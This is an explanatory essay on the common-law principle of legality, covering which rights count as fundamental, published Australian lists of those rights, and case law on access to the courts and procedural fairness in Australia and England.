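# Which rights count as fundamental under the principle of legality

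## How the principle of legality works

Under the principle of legality, courts interpreting a statute presume that Parliament did not intend to override a fundamental right unless the statute does so in express words or by necessary implication. A necessary implication is an unstated meaning that the statute's words and purpose compel. Most of these rights come from the common law, which judges have developed through their decisions. One example is the right to keep strangers out of one's house.

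The presumption matters because legislatures write in general terms. They cannot foresee every case, so they give a minister power to make "rules" for prisons or forbid "immigration" by certain people, and leave the courts to decide what those words cover. Read as broadly as possible, such words can take away rights that no member of the legislature had in mind.

A court applies the principle in two steps. It first asks whether the statute, as the government or another party reads it, would limit a fundamental right. If not, the presumption does not apply and the court interprets the statute in the ordinary way. If so, the court asks whether the words are clear enough to have that effect, and if they are not, it adopts a narrower reading that does not limit the right. A "fundamental right" here means any right, freedom or interest that triggers the presumption. The threshold is the test an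 interest must pass to receive that protection.

### Potter v Minahan

Australian lawyers usually trace the presumption to one sentence in the High Court of Australia's decision in *Potter v Minahan* (1908). James Minahan was born in Melbourne in 1876. His father, Teung Ming, took him to China when he was five, and he stayed there for 26 years. When he returned in 1908, the Immigration Restriction Acts barred any immigrant who failed a dictation test, which required writing out at least fifty words that an officer read aloud in a prescribed language. A customs officer read Minahan a passage in English, Minahan said he could not write it, and a constable charged him with being a prohibited immigrant.

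The main argument was about the word "immigrant", which counsel for the prosecution said covered everyone who enters Australia unless something shows otherwise. Justice O'Connor replied that an Australian who spent a month in New Zealand might then face the dictation test on the way home. He quoted *Maxwell on Statutes*, a standard English textbook, in which Maxwell wrote that it was "in the last degree improbable" that a legislature would cast aside basic principles, "infringe rights, or depart from the general system of law" without making that intention plain "with irresistible clearness". Maxwell added that giving general words such an effect merely because they could bear it would give them a meaning the legislature did not really intend.

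O'Connor then reasoned that a person born in Australia whose home was there had a right to leave and return at will, unless an Australian law provided otherwise. The court should therefore not read "immigrant" more broadly than its ordinary meaning to that person's detriment. In ordinary speech, people do not immigrate to the country where they already have their home, and O'Connor accepted the magistrate's view of the evidence that Minahan had never given up his home in Australia.

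Justice Isaacs knew the same rule of interpretation but thought it made no difference in the case. The Act applied to "any person" who failed the test, and he saw no room in such broad words for an exception for people born in Australia. He and Justice Higgins also concluded that Minahan had long since made his home in China. Minahan still won. Isaacs, Higgins and O'Connor agreed that the officer had conducted the test improperly, because he had promised a second, slow reading for Minahan to write down and never gave it.

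The famous sentence came from one of five judges, in a case he could have decided on the dictation test alone. Blaker (2022), in *The Constitutional Principle of Legality*, found that only one High Court judge quoted it in the next 67 years, and that a majority of the court first endorsed it in 1990, in *Bropho v Western Australia*.

### Coco v The Queen

The modern statement of the presumption came in *Coco v The Queen*, four years after *Bropho*. The statute in *Coco* allowed a judge to authorise a police officer to install a listening device, but did not mention entering private premises to do so. Coco was convicted in June 1992, the Queensland Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in May 1993, and the High Court reversed that decision on 13 April 1994 (Queensland Judgments, record of *Coco v Shaw* (1991), an earlier round of the same litigation). According to the Australian Law Reform Commission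 (2016), the question for the High Court was whether the power to authorise installation also covered entry. The court held that it did not.

A person who occupies premises may exclude others from them, and the majority described this as a fundamental common law right. It binds everyone, including the police, so an officer who enters without permission commits a trespass unless some law authorises or excuses the entry. The right therefore easily met the threshold for the principle of legality to apply.

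The words of the statute did not give the police a power of entry by necessary implication. Such a power would have been convenient for the statute's purpose, but a necessary implication has to be more than convenient. The police could argue that a power to install devices is of little use if nobody may go in and install them. But officers can also place a device with an occupier's consent, or somewhere they are already entitled to be, so the power is still useful without any trespass.

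The four judges in the majority required some sign that the legislature had considered the right and had also decided to restrict it. The sign had to come in "unmistakable and unambiguous language". General words would rarely be enough because, however plain they look otherwise, they are often ambiguous about whether they interfere with a right. Chen, in *The Principle of Legality* (2015), treats the judges' explanation as the authoritative account of how much clarity is required.

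If the statute were the same but the law treated an occupier's wish to keep people out as an ordinary interest rather than a fundamental right, the court would have no reason to look for unmistakable language. It would read "install" as most people would. Permission to do a job normally covers the steps the job requires, and someone has to get inside a private building to hide a microphone there. The police would probably have won. Because the same wording can produce a different result in this way, it matters a great deal which interests count as fundamental.

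An interest that is not on the list may still be protected. Varuhas (2020), in another article called *The Principle of Legality*, notes that a weaker presumption in favour of keeping common law rules may apply to interests not weighty enough to trigger the full one. It is hard to say how much this would have helped Coco. A power to plant listening devices implies that police are allowed to go where they need to plant them, and a weak presumption may not be enough to rebut that inference.

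Words that seem clear can also fail to override a listed right. The Australian Law Reform Commission gives the example of *Puntoriero v Water Administration Ministerial Corporation* (1999), in which a public water supplier had sent contaminated water to a couple who used it on their potato crop. The supplier relied on a provision that barred legal action against it for loss resulting from the exercise of its functions. That wording seems to cover supplying water, but the High Court allowed the negligence claim to proceed. Justice Kirby explained that courts read such immunities strictly because they assume that legislators do not take away a person's legal rights against a public body without clear language.

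In each of these cases the court was deciding how far a provision reached, rather than reviewing how an official had used a power that plainly existed. Courts sometimes review the use of a power more strictly when important interests are at stake, which is called heightened scrutiny. An interest may justify heightened scrutiny without justifying a narrower reading of the power itself.

### Rights that Parliament can still remove

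Parliament can remove any of these rights by passing a statute that is clear enough, which is why Chen calls the presumption "entirely rebuttable". Calling a right "fundamental" here does not put it beyond the reach of ordinary politics, as the United States Constitution does with the rights it protects. O'Connor accepted in 1908 that, subject to the Constitution, the Australian legislature could control the comings and goings of its own people if it chose. If the statute in *Coco* had provided that officers may enter premises, by force if need be, to install a device, the occupier's right to exclude them would have been just as fundamental, but it would have given way.

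A recent English case about sanctions on Russia shows that the principle of legality does not help a claimant when the wording is clear, however harsh the rule might seem. Sarvar Ismailov is a nephew of Alisher Usmanov, a businessman said to be close to Vladimir Putin. In July 2022 the government extended its sanctions regulations to the "immediate family" of people already covered, including nephews, and the Foreign Office then sanctioned Ismailov. He argued that exposing him to sanctions because of an accident of birth violated the principle of legality. As the UK Human Rights Blog reports in *What does the principle of "legality" mean in public law?* (2026), Mr Justice Saini called it a "narrow principle of construction and no more" and rejected the argument because he found the scheme clear and unambiguous.

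Saini also restated how the presumption applies to delegated legislation, the rules that a minister or other body makes under a power given by statute. Parliament cannot use general words to override fundamental rights or to give someone else the power to do so. A minister who wants to make rules that cut into such a right therefore needs clear authority in the parent Act. This gives the presumption much of its force in practice, because a court that reads the parent Act narrowly can hold the minister's rules invalid and leave the Act in place.

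Parliament can override fundamental rights, but courts require it to use clear words. The majority in *Coco* thought this requirement would make legislators pay more attention to how their bills affect rights. In *Simms*, a later case about prisoners and journalists, the House of Lords argued that Parliament must accept the political consequences of overriding rights. Scholars disagree about whether the presumption describes what legislators really intend or protects certain rights whatever they intend.

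### Other uses of the name

Lawyers also use the phrase "principle of legality" for at least two other ideas. In criminal law it usually means no punishment without law. The state may not convict people for conduct that was not an offence when they engaged in it, or impose a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. This rule is separate from the presumption about fundamental rights, although a court may well use the presumption to avoid reading a new offence as applying to past conduct.

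The other use comes from the European Convention on Human Rights. When a state interferes with certain Convention rights, such as respect for private life, the interference must have a basis in law. People must be able to find that law, and it must be precise enough for them to foresee, with advice if necessary, how it may affect them. Ismailov also made this argument, and according to the UK Human Rights Blog, Saini considered it separately from the presumption and rejected it too.

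The two tests can give different results. If a statute expressly allowed any police officer to enter any home at any time for any reason, its meaning would be unambiguous, so the presumption would not protect the householder. The statute might still fail the European test, because a power without limits gives people no way to foresee when the police will use it and no protection against arbitrary use.

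Australian judges sometimes use "principle of legality" as an umbrella term for a family of presumptions about statutes. The term most often refers to the best known of these, the presumption about fundamental rights.

### Who draws the list

The presumption matters more in some countries than in others. Australia has no national bill of rights. Its Constitution protects some rights from legislation, and Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights statutes, but the presumption is often the only argument available to someone who says that a federal law restricts rights too much. In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as they can. The common law presumption also applies there and can protect rights that the Convention does not cover. New Zealand likewise has both the presumption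 and a rights statute, the Bill of Rights Act 1990.

Common law judges have no list of fundamental rights like the one in a bill of rights, so they must identify them case by case, and they often give few reasons. O'Connor did give reasons for the right to return home, deriving it from the allegiance that a member of the community owes in exchange for the law's protection. Varuhas observes that English judges have rejected some proposed rights with very little reasoning. He also repeats a complaint by Tom Hickman, another public lawyer, that the authority for many supposed fundamental rights lies in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, a work of political philosophy, rather than in the law reports.

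The list can also grow. Chen describes the principle as "not fixed in nature", and records an unfinished debate about whether it might extend to rights from statutes, international human rights law or the Constitution. An occupier's right to exclude others places a duty on everyone else to stay out, but much of what people call their freedom is only residual liberty, the freedom to do whatever no law forbids. Almost every statute takes some of that liberty away, and if every such loss counted, Parliament would need unmistakable language to regulate anything at all. Judges therefore have to leave some interests off the list, and no statute specifies which, or whether to decide by an interest's age, its importance to the person who holds it, or some other test.

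## Published lists of protected rights

Several Australian judges and scholars have written lists of the rights that the principle of legality protects, and the federal government included one in its instructions for a law reform inquiry. Four of these lists appeared between 2008 and 2015. None binds a court, but they show which rights experienced lawyers expected courts to protect and where those lawyers differed.

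### Who wrote the lists, and why

James Spigelman, then Chief Justice of New South Wales, gave three lectures on statutory interpretation and human rights at the University of Queensland in March 2008. He called the first "The Common Law Bill of Rights" (NSW Bar Association, *Speeches to note*, 2008). He aimed to explain how courts in a country without a bill of rights had still protected people through the way they read statutes, and he took no side on whether Australia should adopt one. Smith (2010), reviewing the published lectures, *Statutory Interpretation and Human Rights*, mentions free speech, personal liberty, freedom of movement, equal treatment of religions, compensation for lost property and the rules that keep criminal trials fair.

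He did show how little his "bill of rights" could do against a determined legislature. In 1934 the government wanted to keep out Egon Kisch, a left-wing Czechoslovak journalist, and used the same kind of dictation test that James Minahan had faced. Kisch was good at languages, so officials tested him in Scottish Gaelic. The High Court held that Gaelic was not a "European language" under the Act, and Kisch won. But the Act existed to keep non-white migrants out of Australia, and Smith observes that the common law did nothing for them for decades.

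*The Common Law and the Protection of Human Rights* (French 2009) lists nine rights from the legal scholar Jennifer Corrin's 2009 report on human rights in Australia. It adds three entries covering personal liberty, procedural fairness, and freedom of speech and movement. Robert French, then Chief Justice of Australia, presented the list to a lawyers' society in Sydney in September 2009. The country was debating whether to pass a human rights act, and critics objected to giving "unelected judges" such questions to decide. French took no position on the proposal, but wanted to show how much judges already did to protect rights.

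Kiefel (2020), who succeeded French as chief justice, repeated all twelve entries from his list in *Human Rights Without an Enacted Statement of Rights*, credited them to him, and added eight more. The additions include open justice (the rule that courts sit in public), the presumption of innocence and the right to examine witnesses. Both chief justices were writing outside court, so neither list is a ruling.

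Justice Dyson Heydon's list is the only one of the four that comes from a judgment. He gave it in *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011), a High Court appeal in a drug case that raised questions about Victoria's human rights statute. The passage quoted by the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC, 2016) contains 22 examples of what the principle of legality protects, including freedom from police trespass, the right in *Coco*, and the liberty to use the highways. No single appeal could have depended on all 22, so later courts need not treat each one as settled. Still, the list is a High Court judge's summary of the law, which carries more weight than a speech.

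The fourth list came from the government. The federal Attorney-General asked the Commission to look for federal laws that encroach on traditional rights and freedoms, and to decide whether each encroachment was justified. The terms of reference, which the ALRC (2015) reproduced in an interim report, specified what to look for in nineteen entries and a catch-all. This task differs from interpreting a statute, where the presumption cannot save a right that Parliament has abolished in plain words. The inquiry was meant to find such laws. An entry on this list therefore shows that the government thought a right worth checking on, but a court would not necessarily presume in its favour. The Commission concluded that the principle gives some protection to "almost all" of the entries.

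### How the lists compare

In the table, "yes" means the list includes the right in some form. The Spigelman column follows Smith's summary, which gives only examples, so a dash there does not mean that Spigelman left the right out.

| Right or principle | Spigelman | Corrin and French | Heydon | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of speech; freedom of movement; property | yes | yes | yes | yes |
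| Fair trial | yes | access to a lawyer only | yes | yes |
| Personal liberty | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Religion | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Access to the courts; procedural fairness; legal professional privilege; privilege against self-incrimination | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Narrow reading of government immunities | – | yes | – | yes |
| No retrospective laws; no crime without a guilty mind; proof of guilt by the prosecution; no appeal from an acquittal | – | – | yes | yes |
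| Protection from trespass and other torts | – | – | police trespass only | yes |
| No stretching of criminal statutes by courts | – | yes | – | – |
| Open justice; habeas corpus; freedom from arbitrary arrest or search; freedom to trade; jurisdiction of courts | – | – | yes | – |
| Freedom of association; reputation; limits on delegating legislative power | – | – | – | yes |

Every list includes freedom of speech, freedom of movement and property rights, as well as the right to a fair trial if access to a lawyer counts as part of it. All three lists that the table gives in full detail also include access to the courts, procedural fairness, legal professional privilege and the privilege against self-incrimination.

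A right's absence from one of these lists is weak evidence that it is not fundamental. Surprisingly, the Commission's list has no entry for personal liberty, one of the oldest rights, and Heydon's has none for religion. Probably no one meant to demote either right. Locking someone up without legal authority is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, so the Commission's entry on laws that authorise torts covers much of what an entry on personal liberty would.

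Entries with the same name can also differ in scope. The Commission's terms of reference list freedom of movement, while Heydon separately lists the freedom to leave and re-enter one's country, which Minahan claimed in 1908, and the use of highways. Corrin has two entries for property, one against taking it without compensation and one against interfering with "vested" rights, those a person already holds. On criminal proof, Heydon lists the standard (how sure the court must be), and the Commission's list has the burden (which side must prove the case).

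The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than if four lawyers had each gone through the cases independently and found the same rights, because the lists partly derive from one another. French discussed Spigelman's lecture immediately before giving Corrin's list. His entry on procedural fairness applies to people "affected by the exercise of public power", and the same phrase appears in the Commission's terms of reference. Kiefel's entry on the guilty mind is close to Heydon's.

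A shorter list from the same period suggests how much the choice of rights depends on the author. *Legality, rights and statutory interpretation* (Rares 2013), a conference paper by a Federal Court judge, gives nine examples of "important common law rights" that attract the presumption. They include personal liberty, procedural fairness and legal professional privilege. They also include trial by jury, which is not in any of the lists in the table, but not freedom of speech or freedom of movement.

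### Entries that are not individual rights

The right in *Coco* belonged to the occupier, but several entries on the lists don't belong to any particular person. If Parliament delegates too much of its lawmaking power to a minister, no particular person has lost anything yet. The Commission's list covers only power delegated "inappropriately", which leaves open how much is too much. Heydon's entry on the power of superior courts to stop lower courts and tribunals from exceeding their authority also concerns how the legal system should be organised. People benefit from that arrangement, but it would be odd to call it any one person's right.

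The burden of proof is harder to classify as either a right or a principle. An accused person has an interest in making the prosecution prove its case, and Kiefel includes the presumption of innocence among the rights that the common law recognises. The terms of reference instead refer to laws that "reverse or shift the burden of proof". The bar on appeals from an acquittal can also be described either way. The ALRC traces it to the maxim that nobody should be in danger twice for the same crime, which protects a person, but the bar works by limiting what appeal courts may do. Whether the principle of legality protects principles of this sort, as well as rights, is disputed in Australia.

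Other entries do belong to individuals, but most are residual liberties, such as freedom of speech, movement, religion, association and trade. French accepted that a person can enforce such a freedom in court only if the interference is also another kind of wrong, such as a trespass. He still thought "residual" too weak a word, because courts read statutes narrowly to protect these freedoms, and they would have no reason to do so if the freedoms were merely what the law had left over.

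A residual liberty can be fundamental, although most are not. French quoted the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who held that the traditional civil and political liberties are important in their own right, and that this justifies protecting them. This explains why a list might include free speech but not the freedom to park on a particular street. It is less helpful for freedoms in between, such as the freedom to trade, which only Heydon included.

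### Why every list is incomplete

French described Corrin's list as "non-exhaustive", and Rares introduced his with "such as". The ALRC treated Heydon's entries as examples and added that there is no settled list. Its terms of reference end with laws that "interfere with any other similar legal right, freedom or privilege". This catch-all allows the ALRC to go beyond the nineteen named entries but does not specify how far, since "similar" could refer to a right's age, its importance or the way the law protects it.

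A list of common law rights summarises past decisions, and later decisions may add to it. Under a bill of rights, courts start with a stated right and work out what follows from it. French, drawing on the human rights scholar Peter Bailey, explained that the common law works the other way round. Judges decide individual disputes, and after enough decisions somebody notices a pattern and names it.

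Native title, the interest of Indigenous Australians in their traditional land, is French's best example. Australian common law did not recognise it until 1992. Courts now require a plain and clear intention before they will find that a statute extinguished it, even if the statute was passed more than a century before 1992. A careful lawyer listing protected rights in 1991 would have left out native title, although courts now treat it as having already affected what those old statutes meant.

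Listing a right does not guarantee that a claim based on it will succeed either. In *Kassam v Hazzard* (2021), workers challenged public health orders that kept unvaccinated people out of certain jobs. They relied on a right to earn a living, which is close to Heydon's freedom to trade, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal said that the common law recognises no such right in any strict sense. Chen reports that the court considered each claimed right separately under the common law. The trial judge had also said to look for such rights in the common law, not in international treaties or federal legislation.

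The phrase "common law bill of rights" can mislead because there is no agreed text and Parliament never voted for one. Meagher (2016), in *The Principle of Legality and a Common Law Bill of Rights*, argues that the High Court has still built something close to a constitutional bill of rights, even though Australia's founders deliberately chose not to have one. He regards this as a striking achievement but a problematic one, because it changes the judges' role in a system that separates their powers from Parliament's. The ALRC suggested that Parliament could show its support for the principle of legality by putting it into a statute, perhaps the Acts Interpretation Act 1901. Judges would still have to decide which rights the principle covers unless the statute listed them.

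### What English lawyers use instead

English law has no well-known judgment with a list like Heydon's. English lawyers work from individual cases and usually compare what they find with the European Convention on Human Rights. *Common Law Rights*, a paper by the leading barrister Fordham, collects decisions on access to the courts, the right to know the gist of the case against you, the right not to be expelled from your country, and freedom from destitution. Fordham does not try to turn them into a closed list.

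The Convention is a convenient checklist because it has numbered articles, and Lord Hoffmann said in *Simms* that much of it reflects the common law. Fordham warns against treating it as a complete list. For example, the Convention's article on fair hearings does not cover immigration decisions, but English courts have required high standards of fairness in asylum cases under the common law. Judges also draw on older and wider sources. When the House of Lords considered the removal of the Chagos Islanders from their home in the Indian Ocean, several judges discussed Magna Carta and Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries*, and the Court of Appeal cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in an asylum case.

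Anyone compiling an English list from these cases would first have to sort them by how the court protected the right. In the case that cited the Universal Declaration, the court protected the right to seek asylum by applying heightened scrutiny to the government's decision, not by reading a statute more narrowly. Lienen notes in *The English Common Law as a Vehicle for the Protection of Uncodified Constitutional Rights* that the UK Supreme Court has only recently begun to call interests such as open justice and freedom from torture "rights", so searching older judgments for that word would miss some interests that English courts already protected.

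## Access to the courts and procedural fairness

Lawyers dispute access to the courts less than any other right on these lists, because the other rights depend on it. An occupier's right to keep the police out of a house gives little protection if the occupier cannot sue when they enter unlawfully. Governments also tend to accept that access to the courts is fundamental. In the leading English case, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the minister conceded that a general power to set tribunal fees did not allow him to prevent people from bringing claims, and disputed only whether his fees had done so.

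The right of access to the courts is also old. In *UNISON*, Lord Reed traced it to Magna Carta, in which the king promised in 1215 not to sell, deny or delay justice. By the early twentieth century, judges were interpreting legislation narrowly to protect it. In 1915 the Court of Appeal held that a statute restricting legal proceedings by people who sued too often did not stop them from bringing criminal proceedings. Five years later, in *Chester v Bateson*, judges struck down a regulation that required a minister's consent for certain claims, because no Act had expressly authorised it.

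### Witham and the fee for a writ

In January 1997 the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts in England and Wales, raised the fees for starting a claim. The fee rose to £120 for claims under £10,000 and £500 for claims without a limit, according to *New court fees denied access to justice* (1997), a law report in The Independent. The same order removed two protections dating from 1980. Before the change, people without a lawyer who received income support, a benefit for those with very little money, had paid no fee, and the Lord Chancellor could reduce or waive a fee in cases of exceptional hardship.

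John Witham, a former businessman, lived on £58 a week in income support. He wanted to sue for defamation and planned to represent himself because legal aid was not available for such claims. Even the lower fee was more than two weeks' income. The court also had evidence about a person on income support who faced eviction and could not afford £20 to join the proceedings.

The statute gave the Lord Chancellor a general power to set court fees and did not require him to exempt the poor. The Treasury and the four senior judges who headed the court's divisions had agreed to the order. Mr Justice Laws and Lord Justice Rose nevertheless held in March 1997 that it was unlawful insofar as it kept people like Witham out of court. The Independent reported that this was the first successful contested judicial review (a challenge to the lawfulness of a public decision) against a Lord Chancellor.

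In *Regina v Lord Chancellor ex parte John Witham*, Laws J observed that earlier judges had called access to the courts a constitutional right without explaining what they meant. He used the phrase in a modest sense, to mean a right that the state cannot take away unless an Act of Parliament specifically allows it. Nothing in the power to set court fees suggested that a minister could use it to turn people away altogether.

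Laws thought that Parliament would in effect have to say expressly that the executive could keep people out of court. This test seems stricter than the ordinary presumption, which a necessary implication can rebut. Varuhas finds support for Laws's view in *UNISON*, at least where a statute is said to bar access completely.

### UNISON and employment tribunal fees

Witham plainly could not pay, whereas in *UNISON* the court had to consider people who might have been able to pay if they gave up enough other things.

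Employment tribunals decide claims about matters such as unfair dismissal, unpaid wages and discrimination, and most of these claims can be brought only there. Claimants paid nothing until July 2013, when the Lord Chancellor introduced fees under a general power in a 2007 Act. A simple claim by one person cost £390 if it went to a hearing. A claim for unfair dismissal, equal pay or discrimination cost £1,200, and an appeal cost another £1,600. People with low incomes could apply for a reduction, but only if they and their partner had less than £3,000 in savings. A woman chosen for redundancy because of her sex could lose that help just by receiving a redundancy payment.

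The number of claims fell by about 66 to 70 per cent and stayed down. The Ministry of Justice estimated that a better economy would have reduced single claims by only about 8 per cent, and in its review it attributed the "sharp, substantial and sustained fall" to the fees. Small claims fell most. The share of successful race discrimination claims that led to awards below £3,000 fell from 34 per cent before the fees to 8 per cent by 2015/16.

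The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and lost in the lower courts. The Court of Appeal accepted that the fees had deterred a very large number of people from bringing claims. But it would not infer that any of them had been unable, rather than unwilling, to pay without evidence about the finances of typical claimants. No individual had testified that they could not afford to bring a claim.

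The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Lord Reed said UNISON had to show only a real risk that the fees would effectively prevent people from claiming, and he thought the fall in claims was too large to explain by choice alone. People usually go to an employment tribunal because an employer has dismissed them or not paid them, which is unlike deciding to buy something.

The judges also disagreed with the government about affordability. Lord Reed held that a fee is not affordable if people on low or middle incomes can pay it only by giving up ordinary and reasonable spending. One example before the court was a single mother who worked full-time as a university secretary. The Lord Chancellor argued that she could save the money by spending nothing on clothes, personal goods, social activities or alcohol. On his figures, this would take two months for a simple claim and three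 and a half months for a more complex one. The usual deadline for starting a claim was three months, although part of the fee was not due until later.

A fee can also deter people who can afford it. Half of the workers who won unpaid wages claims in 2013 were awarded £900 or less, and a quarter were awarded less than £500. Only about half of successful claimants were paid in full, and around a third got nothing. Lord Reed concluded that no sensible person would spend £390 to pursue £500 unless they were virtually certain of winning and recovering the money.

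Lord Reed explained that access to tribunals benefits more than the individual claimant. The government had justified charging the people who use tribunals on the basis that only they benefit. Lord Reed replied that Parliament's laws could become "a dead letter" if people could not enforce them. Employers have a reason to obey the law and negotiate fairly because they might face a claim, even though most never do. Court decisions also settle the law for everyone else. He pointed out that the Lord Chancellor's own written argument relied on more than 60 earlier cases, each named after someone involved in it.

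Ford argues in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law* that this reasoning has significant consequences wherever the state leaves it to individuals to enforce employment or social rights. He represented the Equality and Human Rights Commission in the case and so had a stake in the argument, but the judgment supports him. The UK Supreme Court quashed the whole fees order, which it considered unlawful from the day the Lord Chancellor made it.

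### What access to the courts includes

The right of access applies to tribunals as well as courts. Lord Reed treated this as settled, and it would be strange if a government could weaken the right by sending a dispute to a body called a tribunal instead of a court. The right also covers claims that eventually fail, because people are entitled to have an arguable case decided.

A rule can interfere with the right of access to the courts without blocking access completely. In *Raymond v Honey* (1983), prison rules required a governor to hold back a prisoner's application to the court until the prison had investigated his complaint. The prisoner would have reached the court eventually, but the House of Lords held that a general power to make prison rules did not authorise the delay.

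Reasonable fees are still lawful. Lord Reed accepted that they can help to pay for the justice system and deter frivolous claims. But even when most people could pay a burdensome fee and would still have good reason to sue, he said, the fee must not restrict access more than its purpose justifies. The government had assumed that higher fees would always transfer more of the cost to users. Lord Reed called it elementary economics that a high price can bring in less money by driving people away. The fees had recovered less than a fifth of the tribunals' costs, against a forecast of about a third, and nobody had shown that lower fees would have raised less.

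That extra test is less firmly established than the rule against preventing access. The court had already found the fees unlawful when it reached the test, and discussed it only briefly. Varuhas also finds that the courts did not apply this stronger version of the principle between *Daly*, a prison case from 2001, and *UNISON*. A minister who set a moderate fee today would have less reason to worry about the extra test than about evidence that claimants were staying away.

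The test came from cases about prisoners' letters to their lawyers. In *Leech* (1994), the Court of Appeal considered a rule that allowed prison officers to read these letters and stop any that were too long or objectionable. The rule did not apply once a court case had begun, but a prisoner needs advice before deciding whether to start one. The court therefore treated the rule as an obstacle to access to the courts. It accepted that the power to regulate prisons implied a power to check letters, but only as far as needed to establish that they were genuine legal correspondence.

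*Daly* concerned a policy requiring prisoners to leave their cells while officers examined their legal papers. The House of Lords held that the policy went further than prison security required. Lord Bingham treated access to a court, access to legal advice and confidential communication with a lawyer as separate but closely related rights. More than one of them may therefore protect a letter to a solicitor.

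In *Regina v Lord Chancellor ex parte Lightfoot* (1998), a debtor who could not afford a £250 deposit was also held to have no constitutional right to petition for her own bankruptcy. Singh (2026), an English appeal judge, explains in the lecture *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law* that these basic rights limit official power but do not in themselves allow people to sue for damages. The House of Lords had refused such a claim over a prisoner's legal letters in *Watkins* (2006). Courts are also very reluctant to read a statute as excluding judicial review, though the Supreme Court was divided over whether a clause did so in *Privacy International* (2019).

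### Procedural fairness from Cooper to Annetts

Procedural fairness, also called natural justice, requires an unbiased decision-maker and a chance to be heard before the decision. It protects people earlier than going to court does, because they usually go to court after an official has acted.

The classic case on the right to be heard is *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863). A statute required anyone building a house in London to give the local board seven days' notice, and allowed the board to demolish the building if they did not. The board said it had received no notice from Cooper, and sent workmen to pull down his half-built house without asking him for an explanation. Cooper sued for trespass and won. The Act did not mention a hearing, but Mr Justice Byles said that "the justice of the common law will supply the omission of the legislature". The judges thought hearing Cooper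 would have been very little trouble for the board, and he might have had a good answer.

For part of the twentieth century, English judges applied the duty of procedural fairness mainly to officials whose work resembled a court's. The House of Lords rejected that limit in *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), in which a police authority had dismissed its chief constable without a proper hearing. Australian judges also came to apply the duty widely. In *Kioa v West* (1985), the High Court set aside deportation orders against a Tongan man and his wife because immigration officials had relied on a damaging allegation against him without letting him respond.

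*Annetts v McCann* (1990) shows that a threat to reputation can be enough to attract natural justice. The parents of a sixteen-year-old boy who had died in Western Australia wanted their lawyer to address the coroner at the end of the inquest. The coroner believed the statute allowed him to refuse. The High Court held that the parents were entitled to address him about any finding that might damage their own reputation or their son's. Three of the judges said it was settled that natural justice applies when an official can prejudice someone's "rights, interests or legitimate expectations", unless "plain words of necessary intendment" exclude it.

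A parent's interest in a dead child's reputation would probably not count as a fundamental right, but an ordinary interest was enough to trigger the protected right, which was the right to a fair procedure. Procedural fairness can therefore help people whose underlying interest is not fundamental, although it guarantees them only a chance to be heard, not the decision they want.

In an October 2010 lecture, Chief Justice French of the High Court of Australia drew on the scholar Ian Holloway to give several reasons for protecting procedural fairness. A hearing may lead to better decisions and give the public more confidence in them. It also treats the person affected with respect, which is a reason to hold one even when the official is unlikely to change their mind.

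### Saeed and the missing hearing

The strength of the Australian presumption is clearest in the High Court of Australia's *Saeed v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2010). Saeed, a Pakistani citizen, applied from abroad for a skilled worker's visa and supplied documents to show that she had worked as a cook. Australian officials in Pakistan investigated and found that the restaurant kept no employee records. Someone also told them that no woman had ever worked in its kitchen. An official refused the visa in July 2008, and Saeed learned of this evidence only from the refusal letter.

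The Migration Act contained a code for handling visa applications. Section 57 required officials to show applicants certain unfavourable information and invite a response, but only if the visa could be granted while they were in Australia and a refusal could be reviewed under the Act. Saeed's application met neither condition. Under section 51A, the code was an "exhaustive statement" of the hearing rule "in relation to the matters it deals with".

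The government argued that Parliament had written a complete code, had decided who should see unfavourable information, and had left out people in Saeed's position. Two lower courts agreed. Parliament had also added section 51A after the High Court held in an earlier case that the code did not displace the common law, so there was good reason to think it meant the new section to do so.

All six High Court judges nevertheless found for Saeed. They held that the "matter" section 57 dealt with was giving information to applicants entitled to it under that section. It did not deal with informing applicants abroad, so the code was not exhaustive about them and the common law still applied. Officials should have let her answer the evidence about the restaurant. The court quashed the refusal and ordered the minister to reconsider her application, but did not decide whether she had been a cook.

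Parliament gave only applicants in Australia a statutory right to respond, so on this reading applicants abroad kept the common law right, which may be broader. It is hard to believe that Parliament planned this. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the judges insisted on interpreting the words of the Act before looking at outside material such as explanatory statements to Parliament. Parliament could exclude natural justice only with unmistakable language, and the qualification in section 51A left room for doubt.

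Chen (2018), in *The French Court and the Principle of Legality*, includes *Saeed* among the most significant cases on the principle from French's time as chief justice. He argues that the court then sometimes preferred a strained reading of a statute to the literal one, even when official explanations of the statute contradicted the strained reading. *Saeed* is a milder example, because the judges could rely on the statute's words "in relation to the matters it deals with". Without those words, the government would have had a much better chance of winning.

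### The English duty of fairness

English judges usually describe fairness as a duty that comes with a power. When Parliament lets an official make a decision that may harm someone, judges presume that Parliament meant the official to act fairly, and then ask what fairness requires in the circumstances. They do not normally begin by asking whether fairness is a fundamental right.

In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the Parole Board had considered three prisoners' cases on paper and refused them oral hearings. The authorities had recalled Osborn to prison soon after his release, saying he had broken his curfew. The other two were serving indeterminate sentences, which have no fixed release date, and had completed their minimum terms. The Supreme Court held that the board had treated all three unfairly.

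Lord Reed said that the board should hold an oral hearing whenever fairness requires one, given the facts and what is at stake for the prisoner. It should not refuse merely because release seems unlikely or a hearing would cost money. A hearing may improve the decision, and prisoners also have a legitimate interest in taking part in decisions about their release. Lord Reed based this on the common law before considering the European Convention on Human Rights.

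He also held that judges must decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair, rather than ask only whether the board had reasonably thought so. This leaves officials much less discretion over procedure than over the decision itself. As Singh notes, Lord Browne-Wilkinson warned in *Pierson* (1998) that judges had no general right to quash a decision just because they considered the result unfair.

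### Whether the difference changes any result

Judges have played down the difference between a protected right to fairness and a duty of fairness they read into a power. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The common law* describes a long debate about whether the duty comes from the common law or from the statute. In 2012 the High Court called this a false choice. The presumptions judges use to interpret statutes are part of the common law, so a judge who reads a duty of fairness into a statute is applying both the common law and the statute.

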